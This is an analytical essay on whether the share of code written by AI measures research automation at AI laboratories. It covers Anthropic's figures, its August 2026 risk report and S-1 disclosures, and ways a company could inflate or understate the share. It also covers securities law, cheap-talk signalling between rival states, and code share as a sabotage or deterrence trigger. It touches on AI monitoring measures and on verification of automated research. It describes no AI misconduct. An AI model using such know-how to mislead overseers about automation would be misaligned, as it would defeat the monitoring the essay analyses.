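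AI also did well when people set the goal but left the choice of experiments open. In the April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance in a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and the agents could measure their progress against a scoring rubric, which much research lacks.

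The test of judgement used real work sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude's help. The company found 129 moments when a researcher took the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

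Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a sampling error of eight or nine points either way, but the models were tested on the same moments, so the improvement is probably real.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, as the company says. In a footnote, it reports that on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

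The two results can be combined to ask when Claude would do better overall. If every moment in a session belonged to one of the two kinds, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, its overall rate of wins would be:

win rate = 0.64 × w + 0.20 × (1 − w)

Here *w* is the fraction of moments when the researcher chooses badly. If *w* is 10%, Claude wins 24% of comparisons. Claude would win half of them only if *w* were about 68%, which is hard to believe of professional researchers.

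Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards other Claude models, and the 20% shows that it didn't automatically favour them. The judge's hindsight is a bigger problem. It had access to the outcomes, which were bad for the detours and good for the strong moves, so it probably marked researchers down in the first set and up in the second. The true gap may be smaller than the one between 64% and 20%. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation already under way. Deciding which investigation deserves a month of work, or a large share of the company's chips, is harder, and nobody has published a comparable test of it.

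### Code share beside the other measures

Anthropic is the only company with public figures for both the share of code written by AI and the work that AI leads. The figures come from different months, and the code shares are counted in different ways, so the comparison is approximate.

| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Work that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | low single digits | no figure |
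| October 2025 | about 50% of merged lines, by Redwood Research's estimate | no figure |
| January and February 2026 | 70–90% | under 1% |
| May 2026 | more than 80% of merged lines | no figure |
| August 2026 | a "large majority" of merged code | 26% |
| November 2026 | more than 90% of merged code | no figure |

The phrase in the August row is from the Risk Report, as quoted by Benzinga (2026). For the November figure, Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges. This supports the narrower reading, as a share of merged code, but doesn't show whether Anthropic treated generated files as it did in May.

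An official who relied on code share would have misjudged research automation at Anthropic twice. In early 2026, AI was leading less than 1% of the company's research, but the official would have seen a code share of 70–90% and might have concluded that most of the research was automated. Over the next six months, the share of work that AI led grew at least 26-fold, but the official would have seen almost no change because the code share had little room to rise.

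This is because at AL3 on the automation scale, AI already does large parts of each task, usually including writing code. Once most of a laboratory's work has reached AL3, AI is therefore writing most of its code. Moving from AL3 to AL4 changes who directs the work but has little effect on who writes the code. Code share mainly reflects the earlier change, when people go from writing code themselves to instructing AI to write it.

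The timing of the acceleration METR found fits this account. From March 2024 to October 2025, the slow period in METR's comparison, AI went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code to perhaps half. The faster progress came afterwards. METR treats the slow period as a single trend, so it could have missed some acceleration towards the end, and one company's history can't establish a rule. But evidently the share of code written by AI can rise a lot without an equally large rise in the pace of research at the same time.

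Pistillo and colleagues conclude that measures of this kind are no longer useful. In a footnote, they argue that code share, total code volume and agent workdays all measure how much AI does, that the link between these measures and research progress is uncertain, and that the measures have reached *saturation* or soon will. An indicator is saturated when it is so close to its maximum that it no longer separates different situations. Agent workdays have no maximum, but Pistillo and colleagues think AI now works so fast, and does so much work, that any ratio of AI work to human work will be inflated, and they give the Navier–Stokes project as an example.

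The argument is right about Anthropic today, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore code share everywhere. The figure reflected the shift to coding agents in 2025, when Anthropic had published no automation levels and METR had not yet been inside the company. A government watching a laboratory that is still at 20% could learn a great deal from a rise to 70%. AI can hardly lead most of a laboratory's research while people write most of the code, so an accurate share of 20% would also be strong evidence against advanced automation. A share of 95% is compatible with almost any level of human direction, from close direction of each task to none.

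More direct measures saturate too. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is already at AL3 or above, so that figure will soon be as uninformative as the code share. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has found the benchmarks behind the 1.9 estimate increasingly saturated, and Benzinga reports that Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment for much the same reason. The share of work at AL4 can still rise a lot, as can the share at AL5, which is currently zero.

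In principle, an analyst could learn more from a high code share by tracking the remainder that AI did not write. A rise from 90% to 95% halves that remainder, and a rise from 90% to 99% cuts it by nine tenths. But the remainder also includes files generated by non-AI tools and lines with missing attribution. If non-AI tools produce 3% of the lines that a laboratory counts, its reported share can't exceed 97%, even if nobody types any code.

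## How a figure can be inflated or understated

There is no public evidence that any AI company has falsified its code share. But the figure depends so heavily on what a company counts that the company could usually get a different number without lying. Companies have strong reasons to prefer particular numbers, and those reasons could change quickly if governments began to act on the figures.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

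Companies currently have mostly incentives to report a high figure. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell coding tools, and customers and investors will want to know whether the sellers' own engineers rely on them. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with such a plan has a reason to look highly automated.

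Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its 80% code share while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. According to Fortune, Anthropic was also using the post to urge an industry-wide pause. A high number made the company look impressive to investors and made its warning more urgent, so Anthropic had two motives to favour one, though neither makes the number wrong.

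Internal targets put pressure on individual engineers to raise their share of AI-written code. For 2026, Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. This is a much weaker goal than using AI for 75% of the company's code. If all engineers commit equal amounts and the other 35% use no AI, Meta could meet the target with AI involved in just under 49% of its code (65% × 75%). An engineer who commits 1,000 lines a month, 700 of them from AI, could also pass 75% by asking an agent for slightly more than 200 lines of unnecessary tests.

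404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reported that while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was publicising the 75% figure, employees were sharing memes about how AI was bad at coding and made their jobs harder. Memes are weak evidence about a tool, because satisfied users have less reason to make them. They are also consistent with the 75% figure, since AI could generate most of the code and leave people with the tedious job of correcting it. But they suggest that analysts shouldn't treat a high code share as a sign that engineers find AI useful.

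Companies have a reason to report a low number once a high one has consequences, such as a licensing requirement or a rival's threat of sabotage. Anthropic has already attached consequences to a related number, the pace at which its AI improves. If AI doubles that pace, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety plans, calls for an "eyes on everything" state. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic would then record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It chose these measures itself, but they will take money and time.

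The same acceleration can produce several true figures, depending on what is measured. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if AI doubles the overall pace of improvement, the search for better methods must be going perhaps two to three times as fast, because growth in training compute supplies the rest of the progress and hasn't sped up. If that search depends about equally on chips and labour, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra guesses that the figure for researchers is now nearer ten, since the easiest ideas have already been found. A company could therefore reassure regulators by reporting a twofold speedup and impress investors by reporting a tenfold one, and both figures could be accurate.

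### Ways to change a code share

| Change | Effect | Cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add scripts to the count | Up | Almost none | The total number of lines jumps, but merged lines don't |
| Count AI-assisted code as AI-written | Up | None | Looser wording, such as code that "involves" AI |
| Have AI generate needless lines | Up | Computing power, review time and messier software | More lines for each finished feature, and more code that never runs |
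| Turn off attribution | Down | Almost none, though the company loses a useful record | Labels disappear while spending on coding agents holds steady |
| Have people retype or lightly edit AI code | Down | Staff time | "Human" code closely matches the output of earlier agent sessions |
| Move AI-heavy work to an uncounted repository | Down | Some inconvenience | The counted code shrinks and starts to depend on code kept elsewhere |
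| Change the definition between announcements | Either | None | A new footnote, or a jump that nothing else explains |

Changing how code is counted takes the least effort and very few people. One analyst could add scripts to the count in an afternoon, and the engineers might never hear about it. Generating needless code is much less efficient, because a company that used only this method to get from 50% to 90% would need four new AI-written lines for every line it already had.

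A small laboratory could understate its figure by paying someone to retype AI-written code so that it counts as human-written. If the laboratory merged 100,000 lines a month and AI wrote 90% of them, a person would have to retype just over 40,000 to bring the reported share below 50%. At four lines a minute, that is about one full-time job. A laboratory with the same AI share and 1,000 engineers, each merging 800 lines a day, would need roughly 170 typists, and it would be hard to keep the practice secret with that many people involved.

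Light editing takes less effort because software can do it. A simple program that renamed every variable could push many lines past the 20% difference at which Anthropic's matching procedure stops crediting Claude Code. A company could also hold finished changes until they fell outside the procedure's 21-day window, but this is less likely because it would delay the company's own work.

A laboratory whose true share is 90% can overstate it by at most 10 percentage points but understate it by up to 90. As the true share rises and the penalties for a high number grow, analysts used to suspecting companies of boasting should therefore suspect them of understating instead.

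Only insiders can see most of the traces in the table. Outsiders can compare the wording of two announcements and sometimes see labels disappear from public code. Editing logs, spending on agents and the contents of other repositories are private.

### How a laboratory at 90% could report 48%

A laboratory could report little more than half the true share of its code written by AI without anybody changing how they work. Suppose it merges 100,000 lines in a month, of which AI wrote 90,000 and people typed 10,000. Its main production repository holds 60,000 of these lines, of which AI wrote 51,000. A repository for research tools holds the other 40,000, of which AI wrote 39,000. Ordinary software tools also generate 15,000 lines in the production repository, which the laboratory has not counted so far.

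| Step | Lines credited to AI | Total lines | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| Count only the production repository | 51,000 | 60,000 | 85% |
| Add the tool-generated files to the total | 51,000 | 75,000 | 68% |
| Credit people with the fifth of AI lines that engineers edited | 40,800 | 75,000 | 54% |
| Leave out 4,800 AI lines from a tool that keeps no attribution records | 36,000 | 75,000 | 48% |

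Anthropic has openly made choices similar to each of these, in its May 2026 figure or its customer dashboards. The laboratory could therefore defend each one as normal practice, and it would be very hard to prove that it had picked all four for their effect on the result.

The laboratory could also introduce the changes one at a time to hide growth. If its true share rose from 50% to 90% over two years and it adopted a stricter count with each announcement, it could report about 50% throughout, which would attract less attention than a sudden fall.

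An inspector with access to the records could catch this. The 48% figure implies that AI did not write 39,000 of the 75,000 lines. Other tools generated 15,000 of those, so if the figure were right, people would have written the remaining 24,000. Editing logs would show that people typed only 9,000.

### The August 2026 risk report

The closest real case, which concerns the speed of research at Anthropic, shows how a true statement about a threshold can leave readers with a poor idea of how near the threshold is.

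Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research that the company can meet in either of two ways. It can have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can make two years of ordinary progress in one year. The second counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

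The result of the second test depends on which earlier pace is used as the baseline. According to Zinner, Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a capability index now rises by 15 points a year. If it used to rise by 7.5 points a year on average, the pace has doubled. If its best sustained stretch was 9 points a year, the pace is only about 1.7 times as fast, and the company has not yet reached the threshold of doubling.

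The August report put the speedup below two in its public version and only just below two in its private version. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of the report, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but wrote of the models of 15 July that "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

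Anthropic chose its wording because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and because it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, whereas the threshold requires automation to play a substantial part. However, it believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace until July. Despite METR's disagreement, Zinner notes that, by METR's account, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

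So the public statement was literally true and matched what most of the best-informed people thought. But "less than two" would have been just as true of an estimate of 1.2, which would have been much less concerning. If the estimate were 1.97 and the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the real figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough for a government to ignore it.

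It would be unfair to call the gap between the two versions an attempt to deceive, because Anthropic gave METR the private report and METR could disagree publicly. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, praised it for allowing the investigation. The public report also contained unwelcome news. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), and disclosed a model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release.

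Anthropic's risk reporting is still open to criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that the company concedes several objections without changing its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That may well be right, but any company could give the same explanation for withholding evidence that it had crossed a threshold.

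According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the case for low risk in Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. With 16 people, each answer is worth about six percentage points. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its size and framing, and that the evidence as a whole was inadequate. It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscount looks like a slip, but it favoured the reassuring answer, and the public could not have noticed it.

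Anthropic also changed the definitions of two thresholds between reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Researchers may have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more about the risk, but an outsider who saw only "threshold not met" in both reports would have missed the change.

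### What the S-1 says

Anthropic's position on automated research changed quickly once it was writing for investors. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- **2 November:** It added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
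- **10 November:** It announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It dropped the statement about current models.

The policy allows a decision based on expectations, which is reasonable because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for them will act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than past results. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the evidence it asked METR to redact included some of its forecasts.

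The evidence had also changed since the summer. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks before METR's findings came out, according to Mowshowitz, and later estimates were higher. The November decision therefore doesn't show that the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it. In a system card published on 9 November, Anthropic also judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

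Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's lawyers may have influenced that, since a company selling shares has to be careful about leaving out important facts.

The clearest public pointer to what Anthropic's S-1 says about AI-written code is the headline of a French trade article, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which puts the share of Claude's code written by Claude at 90%. "Claude's code" might mean the software behind the model, the Claude Code product or all the code Anthropic merges. Anthropic is legally answerable for the filing's wording but not for a journalist's headline, so an analyst should quote the filing itself, along with any definition it gives.

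A company takes on more legal risk by publishing a figure in an S-1 than in a blog post, but nobody in government has confirmed the figure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

### The legal cost of a false figure

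Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of an important fact, or left out a fact needed to stop it from misleading them. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. If a false figure led investors to overpay by 2% in a $50 billion offering, they would lose $1 billion.

The other is Rule 10b-5, a general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. It covers earnings calls, interviews and blog posts, so it could apply to Pichai's figures as well as Anthropic's. It is harder to enforce because the SEC or an investor has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

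In both cases the fact has to be *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A few percentage points of code share probably wouldn't be material for Google, which makes most of its money from advertising. They could be material for Anthropic, if automating its own research is the core of its business plan.

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice often called *AI washing*. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about the AI they used. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through software removed the need for human order-taking, when the great majority of orders needed human help. The SEC did not fine the company. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping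 app, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed purchases. Prosecutors said that contract workers made the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

The Presto and Nate cases are the most relevant because both concerned how much work AI was doing without people. But they involved claims that were false under any reasonable definition. A company that reported 90% because it had included scripts would have a much better defence, especially if it had disclosed this in a footnote. The fines were also small for a leading laboratory. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so $400,000 would be about three minutes' worth. Its directors would probably worry more about shareholder lawsuits and the embarrassment of a public case.

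This liability discourages executives from giving precise figures, even accurate ones. An executive who says "more than 80%" takes less risk than one who says 83.4%, and leaving "code" undefined reduces the risk further. That may be one reason companies readily publish these percentages, usually without explaining them.

The law also gives less protection against low figures. Somebody who bought shares in a company that understated its automation may have paid too little for them, and would struggle to show a loss. A shareholder who sold too cheaply could sue under Rule 10b-5, but would have to prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. A company can also stop publishing the figure. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

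California's frontier AI act, SB 53, is better suited to addressing understated figures. Passed in 2025, it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It could apply to a company that lied about crossing its own threshold for automated research. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a laboratory that reported 48% by a method it had published would probably try to rely on that exemption.

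## Whether the figures can work as signals between states

A foreign government that reads a company's code share can't inspect the code and will struggle to hold anyone to account if the figure is false, so it can only consider what sort of laboratory would publish such a figure. Economists and political scientists who study this problem distinguish two kinds of statement. *Cheap talk* requires no sacrifice from the speaker, whether or not it is true. A *costly signal* would require a greater sacrifice from a dishonest sender than from an honest one, so it carries information even between rivals.

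A percentage that an executive mentions on stage is close to cheap talk, but it may still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants the listener to do.

### When cheap talk informs

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer with an easy job and a demanding job to fill, and an applicant who alone knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily check how well she does it, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing. More generally, talk is uninformative when the sender always wants the same response (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024).

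Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models cases where the two sides' interests partly overlap. The sender can credibly report which of several ranges the truth falls in, but not exactly where. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the more the receiver can learn.

For example, a rival state wants to know how far a laboratory has automated its research, on a scale from 0 to 100, and at first thinks every value equally likely. The laboratory knows the value and would like the rival to believe one 10 points lower. An exact figure is useless because the laboratory would shade it down, the rival would allow for that, and the laboratory would shade it down further. But the laboratory can honestly report whether the value is below or above 70. The rival will then guess the middle of the reported range, 35 for "below 70"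 and 85 for "above 70". A laboratory at 80 tells the truth because it would like the rival to believe 70, and 85 is closer to 70 than 35 is.

In a standard version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the number of different statements that the rival can believe falls quickly as interests diverge:

| How far below the truth the laboratory wants the rival's guess to be | Largest number of credible statements |
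|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, which tells the rival nothing |

A laboratory that expects a mildly unfriendly reaction might be in one of the upper rows. A laboratory that expects sabotage if its number is high will want the rival to believe the number is very low, whether or not it is, so it belongs in the last row.

Listeners can also ignore all cheap talk. In theory this is always consistent, but Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd between people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. An official in Beijing who reads that AI generates 75% of Google's new code can easily see a motive, since Google sells coding tools. The official should suspect that the figure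 is too high, but has little reason to think that Google was trying to mislead China.

### One figure for several audiences

Companies aim these figures mostly at customers and investors, but also at lawmakers. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reported that Jack Clark wanted to give people "a sense of what's coming" and to brief lawmakers before they heard about recursive self-improvement from others. A rival state can follow these public statements too, and the company can't give it a different number without contradicting itself in public.

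Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. In one example, a firm speaks to investors while a competitor listens. The firm will be honest in public if, whatever the truth is, it gains more in total when both audiences believe the truth than when both believe the opposite.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate this test for a laboratory that is either heavily or lightly automated. Each number is how much better off the laboratory is, in billions of dollars, if the audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

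| Audience | Heavily automated laboratory | Lightly automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors | +10 | −2 |
| Rival state that only watches | −3 | +3 |
| Total | +7 | +1 |
| Rival state that threatens sabotage | −50 | +50 |
| Total with customers and investors | −40 | +48 |

If a laboratory spoke only to customers, it would exaggerate when it had little automation, because telling the truth would lower its payoff by 2. If it spoke only to the rival, it would understate its automation when it had a lot, because telling the truth would lower its payoff by 3. When it speaks publicly to both, it tells the truth in either case, because it gains more from one audience than it loses with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. This result suggests that some foreign attention could make code shares more reliable than sales talk normally is.

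The threat of sabotage destroys this balance. A heavily automated laboratory is now 40 better off if everyone believes it is lightly automated, so it will claim to be. A lightly automated laboratory will truthfully say the same, and nobody can tell them apart. Customers lose the information too, even though the company's relationship with them has not changed.

The model allows only a true statement and its opposite, but a company can usually change how it counts and stay truthful, which makes the problem worse. A company that wouldn't risk a lie might switch to a stricter count in the month after a government announced a threshold.

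The figures are also harder to read as signals between states because the laboratory's own government may not control what the company says or know whether it is true. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue with China meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own early-warning threshold for automated research. An official in Beijing could have read the filing as a warning approved by Washington, a commercial boast, or a lawyer's precaution. Washington could have denied any part in it, but it could have issued the same denial if it had been involved.

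### What would make a signal costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a message to another state believable. One is to *sink costs*, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. The other is to *tie hands*, by making a public commitment that will embarrass the leader at home if the leader doesn't keep it. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff. But Fearon notes that this logic doesn't seem to work in some real cases, so neither kind of signal is proof.

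Fearon's distinction was about a state's willingness to fight, but it also applies to a code share, which concerns what a laboratory can do. US securities law makes a falsely high figure somewhat costly, so a high figure in a share-offering document is decent evidence that the company's code share is high by some defensible count. The law does much less to deter a falsely low figure, which is what a worried rival most needs to rule out.

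A laboratory that wanted to prove it had not automated its research would have to do something that would be much harder for a fully automated laboratory. It might let foreign inspectors watch its staff approve every large training run. A laboratory that already works this way would lose some privacy, while a fully automated one would have to slow its research to the speed of human approval or fake the approvals convincingly.

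### What a claim of 90% is worth

Even if every company answers honestly, a high code share may be weak evidence of full automation, because so many laboratories without full automation can report one too. The size of the effect depends on three quantities, and the values here are purely illustrative:

- Before hearing anything, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory is fully automated.
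- 90% of fully automated laboratories would claim a code share of "90% or more".
- 60% of other laboratories would make the same claim.

Among 2,000 hypothetical laboratories, 100 would be fully automated, and 90 of those would make the claim. So would 1,140 of the other 1,900. That makes 1,230 laboratories making the claim, of which 90 would be fully automated. Hearing the claim therefore raises the analyst's estimate of the chance that a laboratory is fully automated only from 5% to about 7%.

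An audited measure of automation might flag the same 90% of fully automated laboratories but only 5% of the others. That would be 90 fully automated laboratories and 95 others, so the analyst's belief that a flagged laboratory is fully automated would rise to 49%. Almost all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms.

A lower figure also changes how likely observers think it is that a laboratory is fully automated, and a rival's threat to respond above a threshold can change what they infer from both high and low figures. Suppose that after such a threat, only 10% of fully automated laboratories and 20% of the others still claim 90% or more. A claim of 90% or more would then be evidence against full automation, and a lower figure would be weak evidence for it.

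| Source of the evidence | Chance of full automation after a high result | Chance after a low result |
|---|---|---|
| Company claims with no threshold | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Company claims after a threat | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Audited measure | 48.6% | 0.6% |

In the middle row, a high claim is a reason to worry *less*, because the laboratories with the most to hide have stopped making such claims. A real threat might not shift the numbers that far. But an analyst who kept using the first row after the threat would find strong reassurance in a low figure that should provide none.

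The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. An analyst who began at 20% would go up to 27% after the claim and to 82% after the audited alarm. Two governments with different starting beliefs could therefore read the same press release, both update correctly, and still reach very different conclusions.

### False alarms and missed cases

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that misjudging whether a rival's laboratory has fully automated its research could be catastrophic in either direction. If a state attacks a laboratory that people still run, it could start a cycle of sabotage and retaliation. If it leaves alone one that has fully automated its research, the rival could gain a lead that nobody can reverse.

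How much evidence a state needs before it attacks depends on how much worse it is to leave a fully automated laboratory alone than to attack an innocent one. If the first mistake is *R* times as bad as the second, and sabotage would work, attacking looks better when the chance of full automation is above 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). With *R* at 10, that threshold is about 9%, so a code-share claim that raised the state's estimate to 7% would not be enough.

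A state with a starting belief of 5% would attack without any new evidence if *R* were above 19. After a claim of 90% or more, it would attack if *R* were above about 12.7. The claim therefore changes the decision only for a state whose *R* is between 12.7 and 19. When the claim leads a state to attack, the target will be innocent 93% of the time.

A low code share has a larger effect, at least while companies have no reason to hide a high one. It reduces belief to 1.3%, and a state would then hold back unless *R* were above 76. In principle, the figure can therefore reassure a worried state more than it can alarm an unworried one. But if a state is worried enough to consider an attack, laboratories have a strong reason to report a falsely low share. AI Frontiers likewise argues that it would be rational for China to understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

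The calculation also assumes that sabotage stops the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), questions this. It reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks and missile strikes did not halt development. If an attack delays the project by only a few months, a missed case does less harm relative to a false alarm, and the state should want stronger evidence before it acts.

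States are most likely to miss full automation in laboratories that publish nothing. If 40 of every 100 fully automated laboratories stay silent and 90% of the rest claim a high share, a state relying on those claims will identify only 54, and these will be the more open ones. Punishing laboratories that report high figures would encourage others to stay silent.

Silence is easier to interpret when laboratories can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. If trusted audits were available, laboratories with little automation would volunteer to prove it, and others would start to suspect those that refused. Without audits, a laboratory may stay silent because it is hiding something, because it keeps all its internal information secret, or because nobody there has measured how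 much of its code AI writes.

### What governments and critics have discussed

No government appears to have proposed using the share of code written by AI as a trigger for any action. According to public accounts of US–China talks and UN discussions in 2026, officials discussed incidents, testing and human control, but did not set a measurable threshold for research automation.

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials believed the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first dialogue took place in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect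 national security. President Trump wrote the same week that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although officials had announced plans for the incident line.

The UN Security Council also discussed AI that week. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei asked governments to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Verification comes closest of these ideas to an observable trigger, but Roytburg mentions no specific measure.

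By November, officials had named the US–China dialogue and set its agenda. Bessent said the dialogue on "superintelligence" would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. He also said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either side to slowing development.

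The leaders then met in Shenzhen, where they took opposite public positions, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump nevertheless said the next day that they had agreed to "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which adds that China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. The clearest result was the agreement Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It concerns who makes military decisions, so a laboratory could fully automate its research without breaking it.

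Two critics of the deterrence proposal examine observable triggers more closely, but neither mentions the share of code written by AI. AI Frontiers objects that the proposal relies mainly on computing power, chips and data centres, and wants states to watch for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as talent and energy. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because the company had used far less hardware than they expected. MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

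### As the trigger for a response

Code share has some advantages as a trigger. Both sides see the same number at the same time, so a government that acted on it wouldn't have to reveal its spies or ask third countries to trust secret evidence. It would also give early warning, since a truly high code share should come before full automation. That would partly answer MIRI's complaint that automated research is about the latest trigger a state could choose.

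MIRI lists three conditions for a workable red line. A state must not be able to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must be able to communicate it clearly. A code share of 95% is easy to communicate. The true share probably also meets the first condition, since full automation would almost always push a laboratory's share past 95%.

The figures fail as a way for states to monitor each other, because a rival can see only the reported share, and the laboratory under threat chooses how to calculate it. A self-reported percentage is not enough to detect that another laboratory has broken an agreement, or to meet the higher standard of verifying that it hasn't. Anthropic distinguishes these two standards and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

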